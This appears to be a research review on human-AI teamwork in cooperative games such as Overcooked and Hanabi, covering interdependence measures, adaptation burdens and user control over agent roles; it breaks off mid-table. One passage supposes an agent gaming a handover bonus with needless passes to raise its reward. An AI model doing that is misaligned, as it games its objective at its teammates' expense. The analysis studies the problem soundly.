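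How much people gain from adapting to an AI teammate seems to depend on how much of the team's resources it leaves them. In *Examining the Impact of Varying Levels of AI Teammate Influence*, Flathmann and colleagues (2023) studied teams in which the AI's influence over shared resources varied. People's performance could stop improving when that influence grew over time, while a decrease could encourage them to improve. In a kitchen with two pots, for example, an agent that began with one and later filled both would be increasing its influence.

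This lends some support to the idea that the human-agent teams in McDonald and Gonzalez's study did not improve because the agent left people too little to practise.

The influence study's results have another possible explanation. Someone whose teammate takes less of a shared resource has more to work with, and may achieve more without becoming more skilled. A final round that gave everyone the same access to the resource would show whether skill had improved.

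Highly influential AI teammates could also make people feel a greater mental workload, even though a teammate that controls more of the resources could relieve them of some work. A likely reason is that people have to keep track of what the AI is doing and plan around it.

These effects did not consistently change whether people accepted the AI. Participants accepted a teammate that used its influence to help them with their goals. Someone who wants to serve soup may be happy with an agent that fills every pot, even if they never learn to cook. Acceptance is therefore weak evidence that an agent gives people a chance to improve.

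The study examines how an AI's influence affects people. It doesn't show that training on a shared reward produces agents whose influence grows.

### A better player in a worse team

A strong teammate can also lower the team's score. In *Super Mario Meets AI*, Dell'Acqua, Kogut and Perkowski (2025) put automated players into teams in a Super Mario Party game where characters collect ingredients for a recipe. The automated player was built into the game, and the researchers had not trained it on a team reward.

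Kogut described the design to Harvard Business Review in 2024. Participants first played four one-minute rounds alone, which measured their skill. They then played in pairs. Two pairs played side by side in the same game as a small "firm" and had to avoid running into each other. There were 110 pairs and 12 rounds. After the sixth round, an automated player replaced one member of some pairs.

When playing alone, the automated player collected an average of 7.5 ingredients per round and people collected 6.4. Only 3% of the people did better than the automated player. But pairs in which it replaced one person collected 8% fewer ingredients in the first round after the change than pairs that had stayed together. The gap halved over the next four rounds and was gone in the last. If the solo averages had simply added up, the replacement would have raised a pair's total by about 9%, from 12.8 to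 13.9.

Players who share a space get in each other's way, so solo scores only roughly predict how well a pair should do. But the size of the shortfall suggests that the people became less productive. Columbia Business School's *Understanding How AI Affects Team Performance Challenges and Insights* reports that they did, and that they bumped into other players more often because they were worse at anticipating movements.

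The recovery suggests that people adapted to the character, since one built into a commercial game presumably doesn't learn from its teammates. By the final round, the scores of the two kinds of pair no longer differed, so a researcher who saw only that round would not know that anyone had needed to adjust.

Apart from its effect on the score, Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that automation reduced trust in the team and individual effort. In the surveys, 84% of respondents preferred their human teammates, even though the whole team earned a bonus for doing well. Kogut's explanation is that teams became less sociable, which lowered motivation. People may also have thought their own effort mattered less beside a player who collected more than they did. Someone who thinks this may choose to stand idle while there are still ingredients to collect.

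Any new teammate, human or automated, disrupts a routine, so the effect of adding an automated player should be compared with that of adding a new human. According to an earlier abstract of *Super Mario Meets AI*, the researchers also randomly assigned new human players to some teams. Kogut told Harvard Business Review that all-human pairs playing beside a mixed pair also got worse in the first round after the change, and accounted for half of their firm's loss. These pairs had kept their own partners but still had to adapt to their neighbours' automated one. Kogut described this spread to neighbouring pairs as unique to the automated player.

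The losses were largest in low- and medium-skilled teams. The most skilled teams collected slightly more after an automated player joined, and Kogut suggests that firms introduce AI to their most skilled workers first. This might protect output, but a firm that later gives everyone an AI teammate would still face losses among weaker players, who have the most to learn.

### Is it a problem that people adapt?

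Adapting to a partner is a normal part of teamwork, as Flathmann and McNeese argue, and human cooks do it all the time. When two players meet in a corridor, one has to move. If the agent would lose six timesteps by backing out and the person only two, the team does better when the person moves, so the shared reward favours this. Most people would probably agree that it is fair.

But suppose giving way would take the agent two timesteps and the person six, and the person still moves every time because the agent never does. The team then loses four more timesteps than necessary at each meeting, and the person loses all six. So the defence of human adaptation works best when the agent adapts too and the burden on the person is modest, both of which researchers can check.

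Researchers have not often studied adaptation in both directions. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reviews 50 works on people working with AI, 27 of which involved adaptation. The person adapted to the AI in 12 of them, the AI adapted to the person in 8, and both adapted in 7. The other 23 works covered a single encounter in which nobody adapted. The counts describe what researchers chose to study, so they don't show how often adaptation is one-sided in everyday use.

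A researcher could test an agent by having the person change their plan halfway through a game, for example by circling Coordination Ring in the other direction, and recording how long the agent takes to respond. The researcher would then repeat the test with the agent making the change. If the person soon follows the agent but the agent never follows the person, only the person is adapting. A smooth game at the end of a session can't show this, because it looks the same whoever adapted.

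*NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) explains why an agent might fail such a test even after training with many partners. If those partners never adapt, the agent can learn a routine that works tolerably with all of them and ignore what each one does. The researchers therefore trained partners to adapt to fixed, hand-designed cooks, then froze these partners and trained the final agent with them. The frozen partners can still respond to the agent's actions during a game.

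The kitchen offers three recipes, each of which needs one ingredient from each player, so the players must settle on the same recipe without talking. If both adapt at once, they can repeatedly fail to match, for example when each switches to the recipe the other has just given up. The trained agent learned to wait in some situations and to take the initiative in others. In a study with 25 people, it completed the task more often than the agents it was compared with, adapted within rounds and seemed more responsive to its human partners. These results suggest that an agent can take over some of the giving way from humans.

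The burden on the person is harder to measure. Extra steps and waiting time are easy to count, but an abandoned plan leaves little trace. Some studies use people's own reports. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies*, which introduced the TALENTS agent, used the NASA-TLX after each four-minute game. This standard questionnaire covers mental demand, time pressure, effort and frustration, among other things. Its scores should reflect the strain of compensating for an agent, but a low score can come from easy teamwork or from having nothing to do.

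Standing idle may harm a person's performance only later, when the agent needs help. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) describes "out-of-the-loop" problems, in which people who monitor an automated system lose track of the situation and so perform poorly. One cause is that people become less engaged as the system does more. In a kitchen, someone who has watched the agent cook for several minutes may not know which pot still needs an onion when the agent gets stuck. A researcher could measure this by stopping the agent without warning and timing how long the person takes to deliver the next soup.

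## Measuring whether human and agent depend on each other

Idle time and contribution share measure how much each player did, not whether either player used the other's work. Two players can deliver six soups by each cooking three alone, or by one passing every onion to the other. McDonald and Gonzalez found that people made a growing share of the deliveries, but that share doesn't show whether the agent had cooked the soups they delivered.

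In *Who is Helping Whom?*, Biswas and colleagues try to measure directly whether human and agent depend on each other. They count cases of constructive interdependence, in which one team member's action makes another's possible and the result contributes to the goal. They apply this measure to agents trained with four population methods: COLE, MEP, HSP and FCP.

### Actions that supply each other's conditions

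The measure uses STRIPS, a notation for planning problems that dates from 1971. STRIPS describes a situation as a list of true facts, such as "the middle counter is empty" or "the soup is ready". Each action a then has three sets of facts:

- pre(a), the preconditions, which must be true before a player can take the action;
- add(a), the facts that the action makes true;
- del(a), the facts that the action makes false.

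A program translates the record of a finished game into this form and looks for places where one player's effects supply the other's preconditions. If player j acts at timestep t and player i acts k timesteps later, their actions form an interdependent pair when

add(aⱼᵗ) ⊆ pre(aᵢᵗ⁺ᵏ), with i ≠ j.

Player j is the giver and player i the receiver, and every pair concerns some object, such as an onion.

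The formula is too strict if read literally, because putting down an onion also frees the giver's hands, and the receiver doesn't need them to be free. Biswas and colleagues' search algorithm, in an extended version of the paper, checks only for a match between an effect and a precondition, which is probably what they intended the formula to mean.

A handover can still be pointless, so the definition adds two conditions. A pair is goal-reaching if the final state of the object is part of the goal the team achieved. It is non-looping if the giver never gets the object back in the same state and the receiver had never held it in that state before. A pair is constructive if it meets both conditions and non-constructive otherwise.

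Here is an invented stretch of play in Counter Circuit, where the pot already holds two onions:

| Timestep | Action | Main facts it needs | Main facts it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | The human puts an onion on the counter | The human holds the onion; the counter is empty | The onion is on the counter |
| 46 | The agent picks it up | The onion is on the counter; the agent's hands are empty | The agent holds the onion |
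| 52 | The agent puts it in the pot | The agent holds the onion; the pot has room | The onion is in the pot |
| 80 | The agent serves the soup | The agent holds the soup | The team has served the soup |

The actions at timesteps 40 and 46 form an interdependent pair, with the human as giver and the agent as receiver. The actions at 46 and 52 don't, because the agent took both. The first pair is goal-reaching because the onion ends up in a soup that the team serves. It is non-looping because the human never gets the raw onion back and the agent had not held it before. The program therefore counts one constructive interdependence.

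If the agent had left the onion on the counter, there would be no pair, only a trigger action by the human, which is an action that could have supplied a precondition for the partner. If the agent had moved the onion to another counter and the human had taken it back, both handovers would count as looping. If the agent had still been holding the onion when time ran out, the pair would not be goal-reaching.

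The rule against loops limits the number of constructive handovers. With two players, a raw onion can add at most one, because passing it again would return it to someone who has already held it. The same is true of an empty plate and a finished soup. A single soup can therefore involve at most five constructive handovers, one for each of the three onions, one for the plate and one for the finished soup. In Forced Coordination the maximum is four, since the finished soup is already on the side with the serving area.

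### A partner who only passes onions

Biswas and colleagues first paired the agents with a scripted partner in Counter Circuit. The script followed one half of a plan that Carroll and colleagues had described for this kitchen, and kept putting onions on the central counter. The agent only had to pick them up, fill the pot and serve the soup. These are averages over 50 games:

| Agent | Team score | Constructive pairs | Non-constructive pairs | Partner's handovers that the agent did not take up |
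|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 36 | 0.60 | 1.20 | 89% |
| MEP | 43.3 | 0.83 or 1.83 | 1.67 | 76% |
| HSP | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 100% |
| FCP | 0 | 0 | 0.17 | 100% |

The conference paper gives MEP's constructive count as 0.83 in a table and 1.83 in the text. The extended version has 1.83 in both places, so 0.83 is probably an error. Either figure is far below the 6.59 reported for two players who both follow the plan.

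That comparison figure is 4.43 for COLE and zero for HSP and FCP, which is odd because the most that two players could achieve by following the plan shouldn't depend on which agent is under test. The researchers may have scaled it to the number of soups each team delivered. MEP's 43.3 points correspond to about 2.2 soups, which contain 6.5 onions. If so, MEP's teams took one or two onions from the counter, while players following the plan would have taken all six or seven from it.

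HSP and FCP did worse than they should have done by ignoring their partner. One player can make soup alone in Counter Circuit, so an agent with a solo routine should have scored something. Strouse and colleagues' FCP agents delivered plenty of soup beside untrained partners. In this test, the scripted partner may have blocked the agents, or its onions may have filled counters they wanted to use. A person whose onions went unused would probably stop passing them and try something else. The test therefore shows that the agents couldn't join in with a simple plan, but it provides little evidence of how they would share work with someone who can change plans.

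### Copies and human proxies

The next partners were copies of each agent and human proxies from a public test kit. In this table, "pairs" means constructive pairs.

| Agent and partner | Counter Circuit: score | Counter Circuit: pairs | Forced Coordination: score | Forced Coordination: pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE with a copy | 120 | 10.23 | 200 | 30.43 |
| MEP with a copy | 100 | 1.05 | 140 | 29.5 |
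| HSP with a copy | 120 | 1.82 | 100 | 22.87 |
| FCP with a copy | 60 | 0 | 80 | 16.0 |
| COLE with a proxy | 100 | 7.52 | 200 | 35.0 |
| MEP with a proxy | 140 | 1.05 | 180 | 29.5 |
| HSP with a proxy | 160 | 4.5 | 180 | 30.0 |
| FCP with a proxy | 100 | 6.02 | 120 | 24.0 |

A team of two COLE agents and a team of two HSP agents each scored 120 in Counter Circuit, but the COLE team made more than five times as many useful handovers. The scores alone gave no sign that the two teams worked differently.

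Biswas and colleagues attribute the low counts in Counter Circuit to shadowed equilibria, in which learners settle for working alone because early attempts at cooperation fail. COLE complicates this explanation because its copies learned to use each other's work, even though the agent learned mainly from the game score. But with people, COLE averaged only 1.89 constructive pairs. It seems to have learned to cooperate with partners that pass things the way it does.

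The paper also says that non-constructive pairs outnumbered constructive ones in every Counter Circuit team made up of copies of the same agent. But in its table, COLE had more constructive pairs (10.23) than non-constructive ones (6.58), and FCP had none of either.

Inconsistencies in these figures are another reason for caution. The conference paper presents them as averages, while Biswas and colleagues present them in the extended version as results of the best-performing teams. The scores are all multiples of 20, as they would be in single games, but most of the handover counts are fractions. In Forced Coordination, a score of 200 means ten soups, which need at least 40 handovers. The table lists only about 37 for COLE's copies, even counting non-constructive ones. So either the program missed some handovers or the scores and counts come from different sets of games. MEP's counts are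 also identical with copies and with proxies in both kitchens, which is unlikely to be a coincidence.

### One-minute games with people

Biswas and colleagues recruited 36 students aged 18 to 31 from their university for the test with people. Five took part in a pilot, leaving 31 for the final study, though the paper also describes its results as coming from 36 participants. About 64% had never played Overcooked.

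Each participant practised with a scripted agent and then played 16 one-minute rounds with trained agents, in Counter Circuit and Forced Coordination. After every round they rated six statements about the teamwork. These are the average results, with the number of constructive pairs per soup worked out at 20 points a soup:

| Agent | Counter Circuit: score | Constructive pairs | Per soup | Forced Coordination: score | Constructive pairs | Per soup |
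|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76.2 | 1.89 | 0.5 | 56.9 | 11.37 | 4.0 |
| MEP | 50.0 | 0.92 | 0.4 | 44.1 | 8.69 | 3.9 |
| HSP | 41.1 | 1.38 | 0.7 | 60.6 | 12.05 | 4.0 |
| FCP | 22.6 | 0.97 | 0.9 | 35.3 | 7.06 | 4.0 |

COLE's teams in Counter Circuit are the clearest case of a high score with little interdependence. They had the highest average score in either kitchen, nearly four soups per game. Those soups contained about 11 onions, yet the players made fewer than two useful handovers of any kind per game. In Forced Coordination, COLE's teams scored less but made six times as many useful handovers.

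In Counter Circuit, the handovers that did occur were more often non-constructive than constructive with three of the four agents. Teams with COLE averaged 6.29 non-constructive pairs in the conference paper and 3.29 in the extended version.

In Forced Coordination, the score and the number of constructive pairs rose together (r = 0.81, p < .001) because the layout requires four handovers for every soup. Teams made almost exactly four per soup with each of the four agents. Biswas and colleagues conclude that the score is a reliable guide to cooperation in this layout. But the number of pairs adds hardly anything to the score here, and a high number doesn't show that the agent is a good partner.

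The correlation for Counter Circuit is more informative because players there have a choice. It was only 0.19, so differences in score account for about 4% (0.19²) of the variation in constructive handovers. The number of soups a team delivered in Counter Circuit is therefore a poor indicator of whether the players used each other's work.

### Onions that nobody picks up

Biswas and colleagues also recorded how often the agents failed to take up a handover that the human had started:

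| Agent | Counter Circuit | Forced Coordination |
|---|---|---|
| COLE | 70% | 38% |
| MEP | 82% | 40% |
| HSP | 81% | 41% |
| FCP | 98% | 37% |

The paper describes these handovers as rejected attempts to cooperate. That slightly overstates the evidence, because the program can't determine why someone put an onion down. A player may put it down to fetch a plate, planning to come back for it. Some may also have pressed the wrong key, as most of these players were beginners.

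The agents in Forced Coordination could deliver nothing without items from the counter, or without a partner to take them, yet they still left well over a third of the human's handovers unused. Some of those items were presumably surplus, or still on the counter when the minute ran out. Similar leftovers in Counter Circuit shouldn't count against an agent there. The difference between the kitchens, 32 to 62 percentage points, is therefore better evidence of a missing response than the 98% alone.

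Even that difference may not mean that the agent ignored the person. In Counter Circuit, the agent can also take onions from a dispenser, which may be closer than the onion on the counter. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could look only at moments when the person's onion was the nearest one and the pot needed it.

The FCP row also suggests that the human adapted to the agent. If the agent takes up fewer than 2% of the human's handovers, the human has to put down about 60 items before the agent uses one, which nobody can do in a one-minute game. Yet FCP's teams averaged almost one constructive handover per game in Counter Circuit, so in most of these the human must have picked up something the agent had put down. The count of constructive pairs treats both directions alike, so it can be higher because the human has adapted to an unresponsive agent.

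In the extended version, Biswas and colleagues report that the best-performing COLE team in Counter Circuit left only about 12% of the human's handovers unused. COLE could apparently respond to a person in some games, though one team isn't enough to show what made the difference.

### People who thought the agent responded

Participants rated the agents more favorably than the handover counts would suggest. Biswas and colleagues asked them to rate statements from 1 to 5, with 3 as neutral. In Counter Circuit, "My partner responded to my attempts to work with them" averaged 3.33, and the statement that the partner had tried to work with the participant averaged 3.31. Both were above neutral (p = .0027 and p = .0057). Participants rated the agents' responsiveness higher in Forced Coordination (p = .035).

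The two tests against neutral treat 169 ratings as if each came from a different person, but each participant rated many rounds. Ratings from the same person tend to resemble each other, so the p-values make the evidence look stronger than it is. The averages are also only slightly above the midpoint.

Biswas and colleagues take the mismatch as a reason not to rely on people's impressions alone. Their handover count may also have missed something that people noticed. An agent can respond to a partner without picking up the partner's onion, for example by stepping aside in the narrow loop, filling the other pot or fetching a plate when the soup is nearly ready. The questionnaire and the handover count may therefore both be right, if people felt that the agent had taken account of them in other ways.

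Comparing people's ratings with the agent's actions in individual rounds could help settle this. If people gave high ratings when the agent made way for them and low ratings when it blocked them, the measure is too narrow. If their ratings were unrelated to what the agent did, the ratings are the weaker evidence. The sample is small for such an analysis, and students at one university may judge a game partner differently from other people.

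### A bonus for useful handovers

If the score doesn't reward interdependence, a designer can add a reward that does. Biswas and colleagues tried this in a preliminary experiment with FCP, MEP and HSP. They changed the training reward to

r = r_task + 0.3 × r_teaming,

where r_task is the usual reward and r_teaming measures constructive interdependence. Each agent trained for 5 million timesteps. With the bonus, constructive interdependence rose steadily during training. With the usual reward it hardly changed. The game scores remained comparable.

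This fits the argument that a shared reward is the same whoever does the work. If each constructive handover counts as one point in r_teaming, an agent gains 0.3 points from a handover and 20 from a soup, so it would need 67 extra handovers to make up for one lost soup. A bonus that small can only influence the choice between ways of working that deliver about the same number of soups, and so earn about the same usual reward.

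A small bonus should be less effective against shadowed equilibria. It applies only if the partner picks up the item and the item ends up in a served soup, so a failed attempt to pass still earns nothing. In the invented kitchen from earlier, passing brings an average of 5.3 soups with a random partner, and working alone brings 6. Even if both players earned the maximum of five bonuses per soup whenever they passed together, the average for passing would rise only to the equivalent of about 5.7 soups, so learners would still drift towards working alone.

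In the experiment, the agents did learn to make more handovers. This may be because the trap was easier to escape in the experiment's kitchen than in the invented one, because the training partners picked up items often enough for handovers to increase the reward, or because the researchers scaled the bonus differently.

The training curves show how the agents behaved during training, and the paper doesn't report testing the retrained agents with people. An agent could learn to leave onions where its training partners collect them, and a person might never look there. Five million timesteps is also short compared with the billion that Strouse and colleagues used for each agent, so the scores might diverge later.

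### Good teamwork with a low count

Players can work well together without handing anything over. In pooled interdependence, for example, members work separately and the team combines their results. Biswas and colleagues acknowledge that researchers distinguish several kinds of interdependence in teams, but their measure leaves out the pooled kind. It covers sequential interdependence, where one member's step has to come before another's, and reciprocal interdependence, where members take turns.

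A low count of handovers is a sign of poor teamwork only if passing would have helped. Two cooks who each have a pot, a dispenser and a serving area close by would have a count of zero, but they should probably work separately because any handover would waste time. In Counter Circuit, passing can save a long walk, but the count doesn't show how much the team lost by not passing. To measure that loss, a researcher could compare the team's score with the score of two players who both follow the passing plan.

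The count may also miss some dependence. If one player fills the pot and the other plates and delivers the soup, each needs the other's work for every delivery, even though nothing passes across a counter. Whether the program would count this depends on how the designer writes the actions. Adding the last onion starts the cooking, and the soup becomes ready 20 timesteps later without further action. If the designer doesn't list "the soup is ready" as an effect of adding the onion, the program finds no pair.

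Help that only makes a job faster raises the same problem. The extended version applies the measure to an imagined rescue team of firefighters and nurses. A nurse needs 20 timesteps to treat a victim, or 100 if the room is on fire. Since the nurse can treat the victim either way, putting out the fire isn't strictly a precondition of treatment. Biswas and colleagues therefore make it a precondition of fast treatment. This is sensible, but it requires the designer to decide beforehand which kinds of help matter.

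The rule against loops can exclude useful help too. In another rescue example, a nurse hands a medical kit to a teammate to free up space, takes it back later and uses it to treat a victim. The kit returns to the nurse unchanged, so the program classes the handover as looping. Biswas and colleagues suggest marking the kit as "passed temporarily", so that its state differs when it comes back, but this again requires someone to know in advance that the loop is useful.

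### Handovers that help nobody

A high count can be just as misleading. Suppose a person standing next to the pot with an onion puts it on the counter, and the agent picks it up and drops it in the pot. The onion ends up in a served soup and never goes back, so the handover counts as constructive. But it took two more interactions than if the person had put the onion in the pot themselves, and it saved no walking.

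An agent might learn to do this on purpose if the training reward included a bonus for constructive handovers. At a weight of 0.3, the damage should be small, because the rule against loops allows at most five such handovers per soup, worth 1.5 points if each counts as one. At a weight of 10, they would be worth 50 points, and a slow team that passed everything could earn more than a fast team that passed only what it needed to.

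A stricter measure would count a handover only if it brought the soup to the counter sooner. The program could compare the actual delivery time with an estimate of how long the giver would have needed to finish the job alone. That requires a model of what the giver would have done otherwise, which would make the measure less simple, and the model might be wrong when the giver is a person.

A handover can save time even when it is part of a dull role. An agent that responded perfectly to the scripted partner in Counter Circuit would have cooked and served every soup while the partner put onions on the counter for the whole game. If a person replaced the script, the team would reach the highest count that the plan allows, and the person would be essential to the plan but have only one repetitive job.

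The count also doesn't distinguish someone who likes supplying onions from someone who can do no other job, like the person on the left in Forced Coordination. Since the program records who gave and who received, a study could at least report whether the person was always the giver. To find out whether they had a choice, a researcher could again have them change plans halfway through a game, this time from passing onions to cooking in Counter Circuit, and record whether the agent starts passing onions to them.

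## What makes a role meaningful to the person who has it

Someone who puts onions on a counter for a whole game can be essential to the team and still find the job dull. Studies often ask people only which partner they preferred, and at least five different things can go into the answer:

- Contribution: the result would be worse without what the person does.
- Choice: the person can decide between ways of working that lead to different outcomes.
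- Response: the agent changes what it does because of what the person does.
- Improvement: the person can get better at the task, and the team does better when they do.
- Enjoyment: the person likes the work.

Researchers have to ask people whether they enjoy a role, but they can test whether a person's contribution and skill matter by changing who plays with the agent. Replacing the person with an idle partner shows how much the person adds to the team's score. Pairing the same agent with a beginner and then with an expert shows whether getting better at the game would help the team. If both pairs deliver nine soups in a cooking game, for example, the beginner would not raise the score by practising.

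### Roles with some of these and not others

Suppose that in a cooking game, an agent fills every pot and leaves a plate beside each finished soup, and the person plates the soup and serves it. The person makes every delivery but decides nothing. How much they contribute depends on the kitchen's layout. If only they can reach the serving area, the team scores zero without them. If the agent could have delivered the soup itself, they only save it a few steps. In either kitchen they soon stop improving, because the agent's cooking speed limits how many soups they can serve.

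Suppose the person chooses the recipe and the agent does all the cooking. The person's contribution share is zero by any count of task steps. But if the customers wanted tomato soup and the agent would otherwise have made onion, the person's decision prevented a wasted meal. If the customers would have eaten either, the person still had a choice and the agent responded to it, but the result was no better.

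A role can also be easy and pointless. For example, a person might keep handing plates to an agent that has its own plate dispenser within reach. The agent responds by taking the plates, and the person hardly has to think, but no soup arrives any sooner. The role would still look good on a workload questionnaire and in a count of constructive handovers.

### Card partners people liked less at similar scores

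Hanabi, a cooperative card game, provided early evidence that people want more from a partner than a good score. The players build five piles of cards in the right order, for at most 25 points. They can see each other's cards but not their own, and they have a limited supply of hints about the colour or number of the other's cards. Each player therefore has to work out what the other meant by a hint.

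*Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) compared two agents. Other-Play was trained by reinforcement learning, with the team's score as its reward, and was designed to play with new partners. SmartBot follows hand-written rules. Each of 29 people played three games with each agent without knowing which was which.

The scores did not differ reliably (p = .709), although a study this small could have missed a modest difference. People still preferred SmartBot on nearly every subjective measure, including trust, teamwork and how well they understood the agent.

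The study tested one agent of each kind, so it doesn't show that people dislike learned agents in general. SmartBot uses conventions common among human players, and people may have preferred a partner that gave hints the way they would.

There is also weak evidence that experience helped players more with SmartBot than with Other-Play. More experienced players scored higher with SmartBot (r = 0.25), while the correlation with Other-Play was weaker and not statistically significant (r = 0.19). The two correlations are too close to establish a difference, but if there is one, knowing the game well helps less with a partner that plays in an unfamiliar way.

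Much the same team ran a follow-up study with eight agents and 241 people. In *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025), Siu, Peña and colleagues report that the final score only weakly predicted how much people liked an agent. Better predictors were how varied the agent's actions were, how well it played with other artificial agents, and how often it made moves that were plainly good or bad in the short run.

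An agent makes a plainly bad move when it discards a card it should know it can play. It usually knows this because its partner used a turn to give a hint about the card, so the discard wastes that turn. People who dislike such moves may be objecting to having their hint ignored as much as to the lost points.

But this can't easily explain the earlier preference for SmartBot. In games between artificial agents, SmartBot made this mistake more often than a version of Other-Play did (a frequency of 0.004 against 0.001). It made the opposite mistake, playing a card it should have known was unplayable, less often (0.008 against 0.012).

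### Asking people about their part

A general preference can't show which part of a role was missing, so more specific questions would help. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026) presents two questionnaires. The Perceived Cooperativity Scale has 14 statements about the partner, for example whether it was predictable and reacted to guidance. The Teaming Perception Scale has nine statements, three each about the team, the partner and oneself.

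In one of their studies, 94 students played two games of Hanabi with each of three partners: another person, a rule-based agent modelled on human play, and an agent trained by reinforcement learning. These are average ratings from 1 to 6 for some of the statements, in shortened form:

| Statement | Human partner | Rule-based agent | Learned agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| My partner could use information I shared | 4.6 | 4.3 | 2.6 |
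| I could influence how my partner went about it | 4.4 | 3.9 | 2.8 |
| My partner contributed to the common goal | 4.9 | 4.4 | 2.6 |
| We were a team | 4.5 | 4.3 | 2.6 |
| I contributed to the common goal | 4.8 | 5.0 | 4.8 |

The learned agent had trained only with the rule-based one, and the researchers expected it to be a poor match for people. Its low ratings therefore provide little evidence about agents with more varied training.

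The last row shows that people rated their own contribution about the same whichever partner they had, even when they felt that the partner made little use of what they told it. Attig and colleagues suggest that people tend to rate their own cooperation favourably. They also point out that Hanabi forces both players to take part, so nobody's contribution could vary much. Ratings might vary more in a cooking game where a player can stand idle.

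Until someone tests this, a high rating for "I contributed" is weak evidence that the person really contributed. The statements about the partner seem more sensitive, but they are mostly about how the partner responds. Neither questionnaire covers whether the person got better at the task or enjoyed it, so a study of roles would need more questions.

### Letting people set the agent's jobs

The most direct evidence about choice comes from *Controllable Complementarity*, in which McDonald and Gonzalez built an Overcooked agent with adjustable preferences. Both players earn 1 point whenever the team delivers a dish. The agent also earns individual rewards for three jobs, so its total reward at each timestep is

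r = R + ω₁d + ω₂o + ω₃p,

where R is the shared delivery reward, and d, o and p are 1 when the agent itself delivers a dish, puts an onion in a pot or plates a soup, and 0 otherwise. The training program drew new weights ω from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every game, and the agent could observe its own weights. A single policy therefore learned many ways of working, and a person can later select one by setting the weights. A weight of 1 encourages a job, −1 discourages it and 0 is neutral.

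These weights make the agent's reward depend on who does the work, unlike the shared reward alone. With ω₁ = −1, the agent earns 0 for delivering a dish itself and 1 if the human delivers it, so it gains by leaving deliveries to the human. The onion weight has a larger effect because every soup needs three onions. With ω₂ = −1, an agent loses 3 points by filling a pot alone, which is more than it earns from the dish.

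The first experiment tested whether the adjustable agent was a good partner at all. The 59 participants played 45-second rounds with it and with an ordinary self-play agent, and said which they preferred. Each person made ten comparisons, two in each of the five standard kitchens. The adjustable agent's weights were all set to zero, and participants couldn't see or change them.

In four kitchens, teams delivered significantly more dishes with the adjustable agent, and most people preferred it. The exception was Forced Coordination, where all three adjustable jobs belong to the player on the right. Changing the weights therefore did little to vary the agent's partners on the left, where the human played.

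Preferences followed the scores in this experiment, so people may simply have liked the partner that delivered more. The second experiment could separate the two. Its 116 participants played with the same policy under three conditions:

- With the controllable partner, they chose whether to encourage or discourage "Delivering Dishes" (which included plating) and "Onions in Pot", or leave either neutral.
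- With the fixed partner, they could see the settings but not change them.
- With the hidden partner, they couldn't see the settings.

The program chose the fixed and hidden partners' settings at random, but never chose settings that discouraged both jobs at once. Participants played three rounds with each partner in each of two kitchens. After every round, they rated on a 21-point scale how predictable, effective and enjoyable the partner was. They then chose a partner for a tenth round, and most choices were for the controllable one.

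These are the estimated effects on the ratings, with the hidden partner as the baseline:

| | Predictable | Effective | Enjoyable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed settings, visible | +1.76 | +0.39 (not significant) | +0.18 (not significant) |
| Settings the person chose | +2.09 | +1.55 | +1.39 |
| Each additional point of team score | +0.90 | +1.25 | +1.23 |

Just seeing the settings made the partner more predictable, but not reliably more enjoyable. People enjoyed the partner more when they could choose the settings. The increase was 1.39, only about 7% of the length of the scale. One extra dish had about as large an effect, so both control and the score mattered to people.

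McDonald and Gonzalez also compared the controllable partner with the fixed one while accounting for how closely people thought each had followed its settings. People still rated the controllable partner higher for effectiveness (+0.94) and enjoyment (+0.83), and about the same for predictability (+0.01). Both partners got higher ratings when they seemed to follow their settings, and the increase in effectiveness ratings was about a third larger when people had chosen the settings themselves. People seem to mind more when an agent ignores their own instructions than when it ignores someone else's.

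The experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of choosing from the effect of getting what one wants. The controllable partner did the jobs each person wanted it to do, while a fixed partner did so only by luck. A stricter test would ask everyone for their preferred settings, give everyone a partner with those settings, and tell half the people that the program had picked the settings at random. If the two groups enjoyed their partners equally, the division of work mattered, not the act of choosing it.

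In Asymmetric Advantages, Coordination Ring and Cramped Room, people tended to pick settings that encouraged the agent to do one job and discouraged it from doing the other, although other settings would have delivered as many dishes or more. McDonald and Gonzalez read this as a preference for a predictable partner. People may also have been keeping a job for themselves. In Counter Circuit, one of the two popular settings sent the agent for onions and discouraged it from delivering, which left the deliveries to the person.

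### How much initiative people want

More choices don't always make a role better, because the person has to make them while doing other tasks. In *An Evaluation of Situational Autonomy for Human-AI Collaboration in a Shared Workspace Setting*, Salikutluk, Schöpper and colleagues (2024) varied how many decisions an agent left to the person. In a simulated office, only the person could pick up documents and only the agent could pick up their labels, so filing a document required both of them. They could also sort books, throw away rubbish and answer the door for deliveries.

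The agent followed hand-written rules. With no autonomy, it waited for commands. With low autonomy, it asked what to do next. With moderate autonomy, it suggested an action and waited for approval, and with high autonomy, it acted without approval. A fifth, adaptive version switched between these levels. For example, it brought a label if it was confident about which colour the person needed, and asked if it wasn't.

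Fifty people took part, ten with each version, in three eight-minute trials. Average scores ranged from 197 with low autonomy to 220 with the adaptive agent, but none of the differences was statistically significant. People rated the adaptive agent as the most intelligent, at 3.6 out of 5 compared with 2.1 for the agent that waited for commands. They also agreed most with the statement that it had contributed as much as they had (4.0 on average, compared with 2.2 for the agent with moderate autonomy). With so few people per version, these ratings are only suggestive.

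People responded to only 27% of the low-autonomy agent's questions, and some said they had missed messages while busy with their own work. Many wanted the agent to answer the door without being told. They welcomed the agent taking initiative in its own jobs, but not in theirs. People answered 15% of the high-autonomy agent's requests to change what they were doing, and one person called such requests "inappropriate and going against my own plans".

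An agent can also take away people's choices without asking them for anything. When the agent brought a label of the wrong colour, most people either corrected it with a command or changed their plan to use the label. If they changed their plan, the agent had in effect chosen their next document. One person suggested that the agent announce the label first so that they could decide what to work on.

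Zhang, Zhao and Simeone (2026), in *What Can I Do for You*, took the agent's initiative to its limit. In their virtual-reality game, players opened a door by pushing coloured stones onto matching circles. The companion was a character that ran on GPT-4, a language model, so it had not learned from a shared reward in this game. All 24 participants played in four modes:

| Mode | What the companion did | Workload (0 to 20) | Experience score | People who liked it best |
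|---|---|---|---|---|
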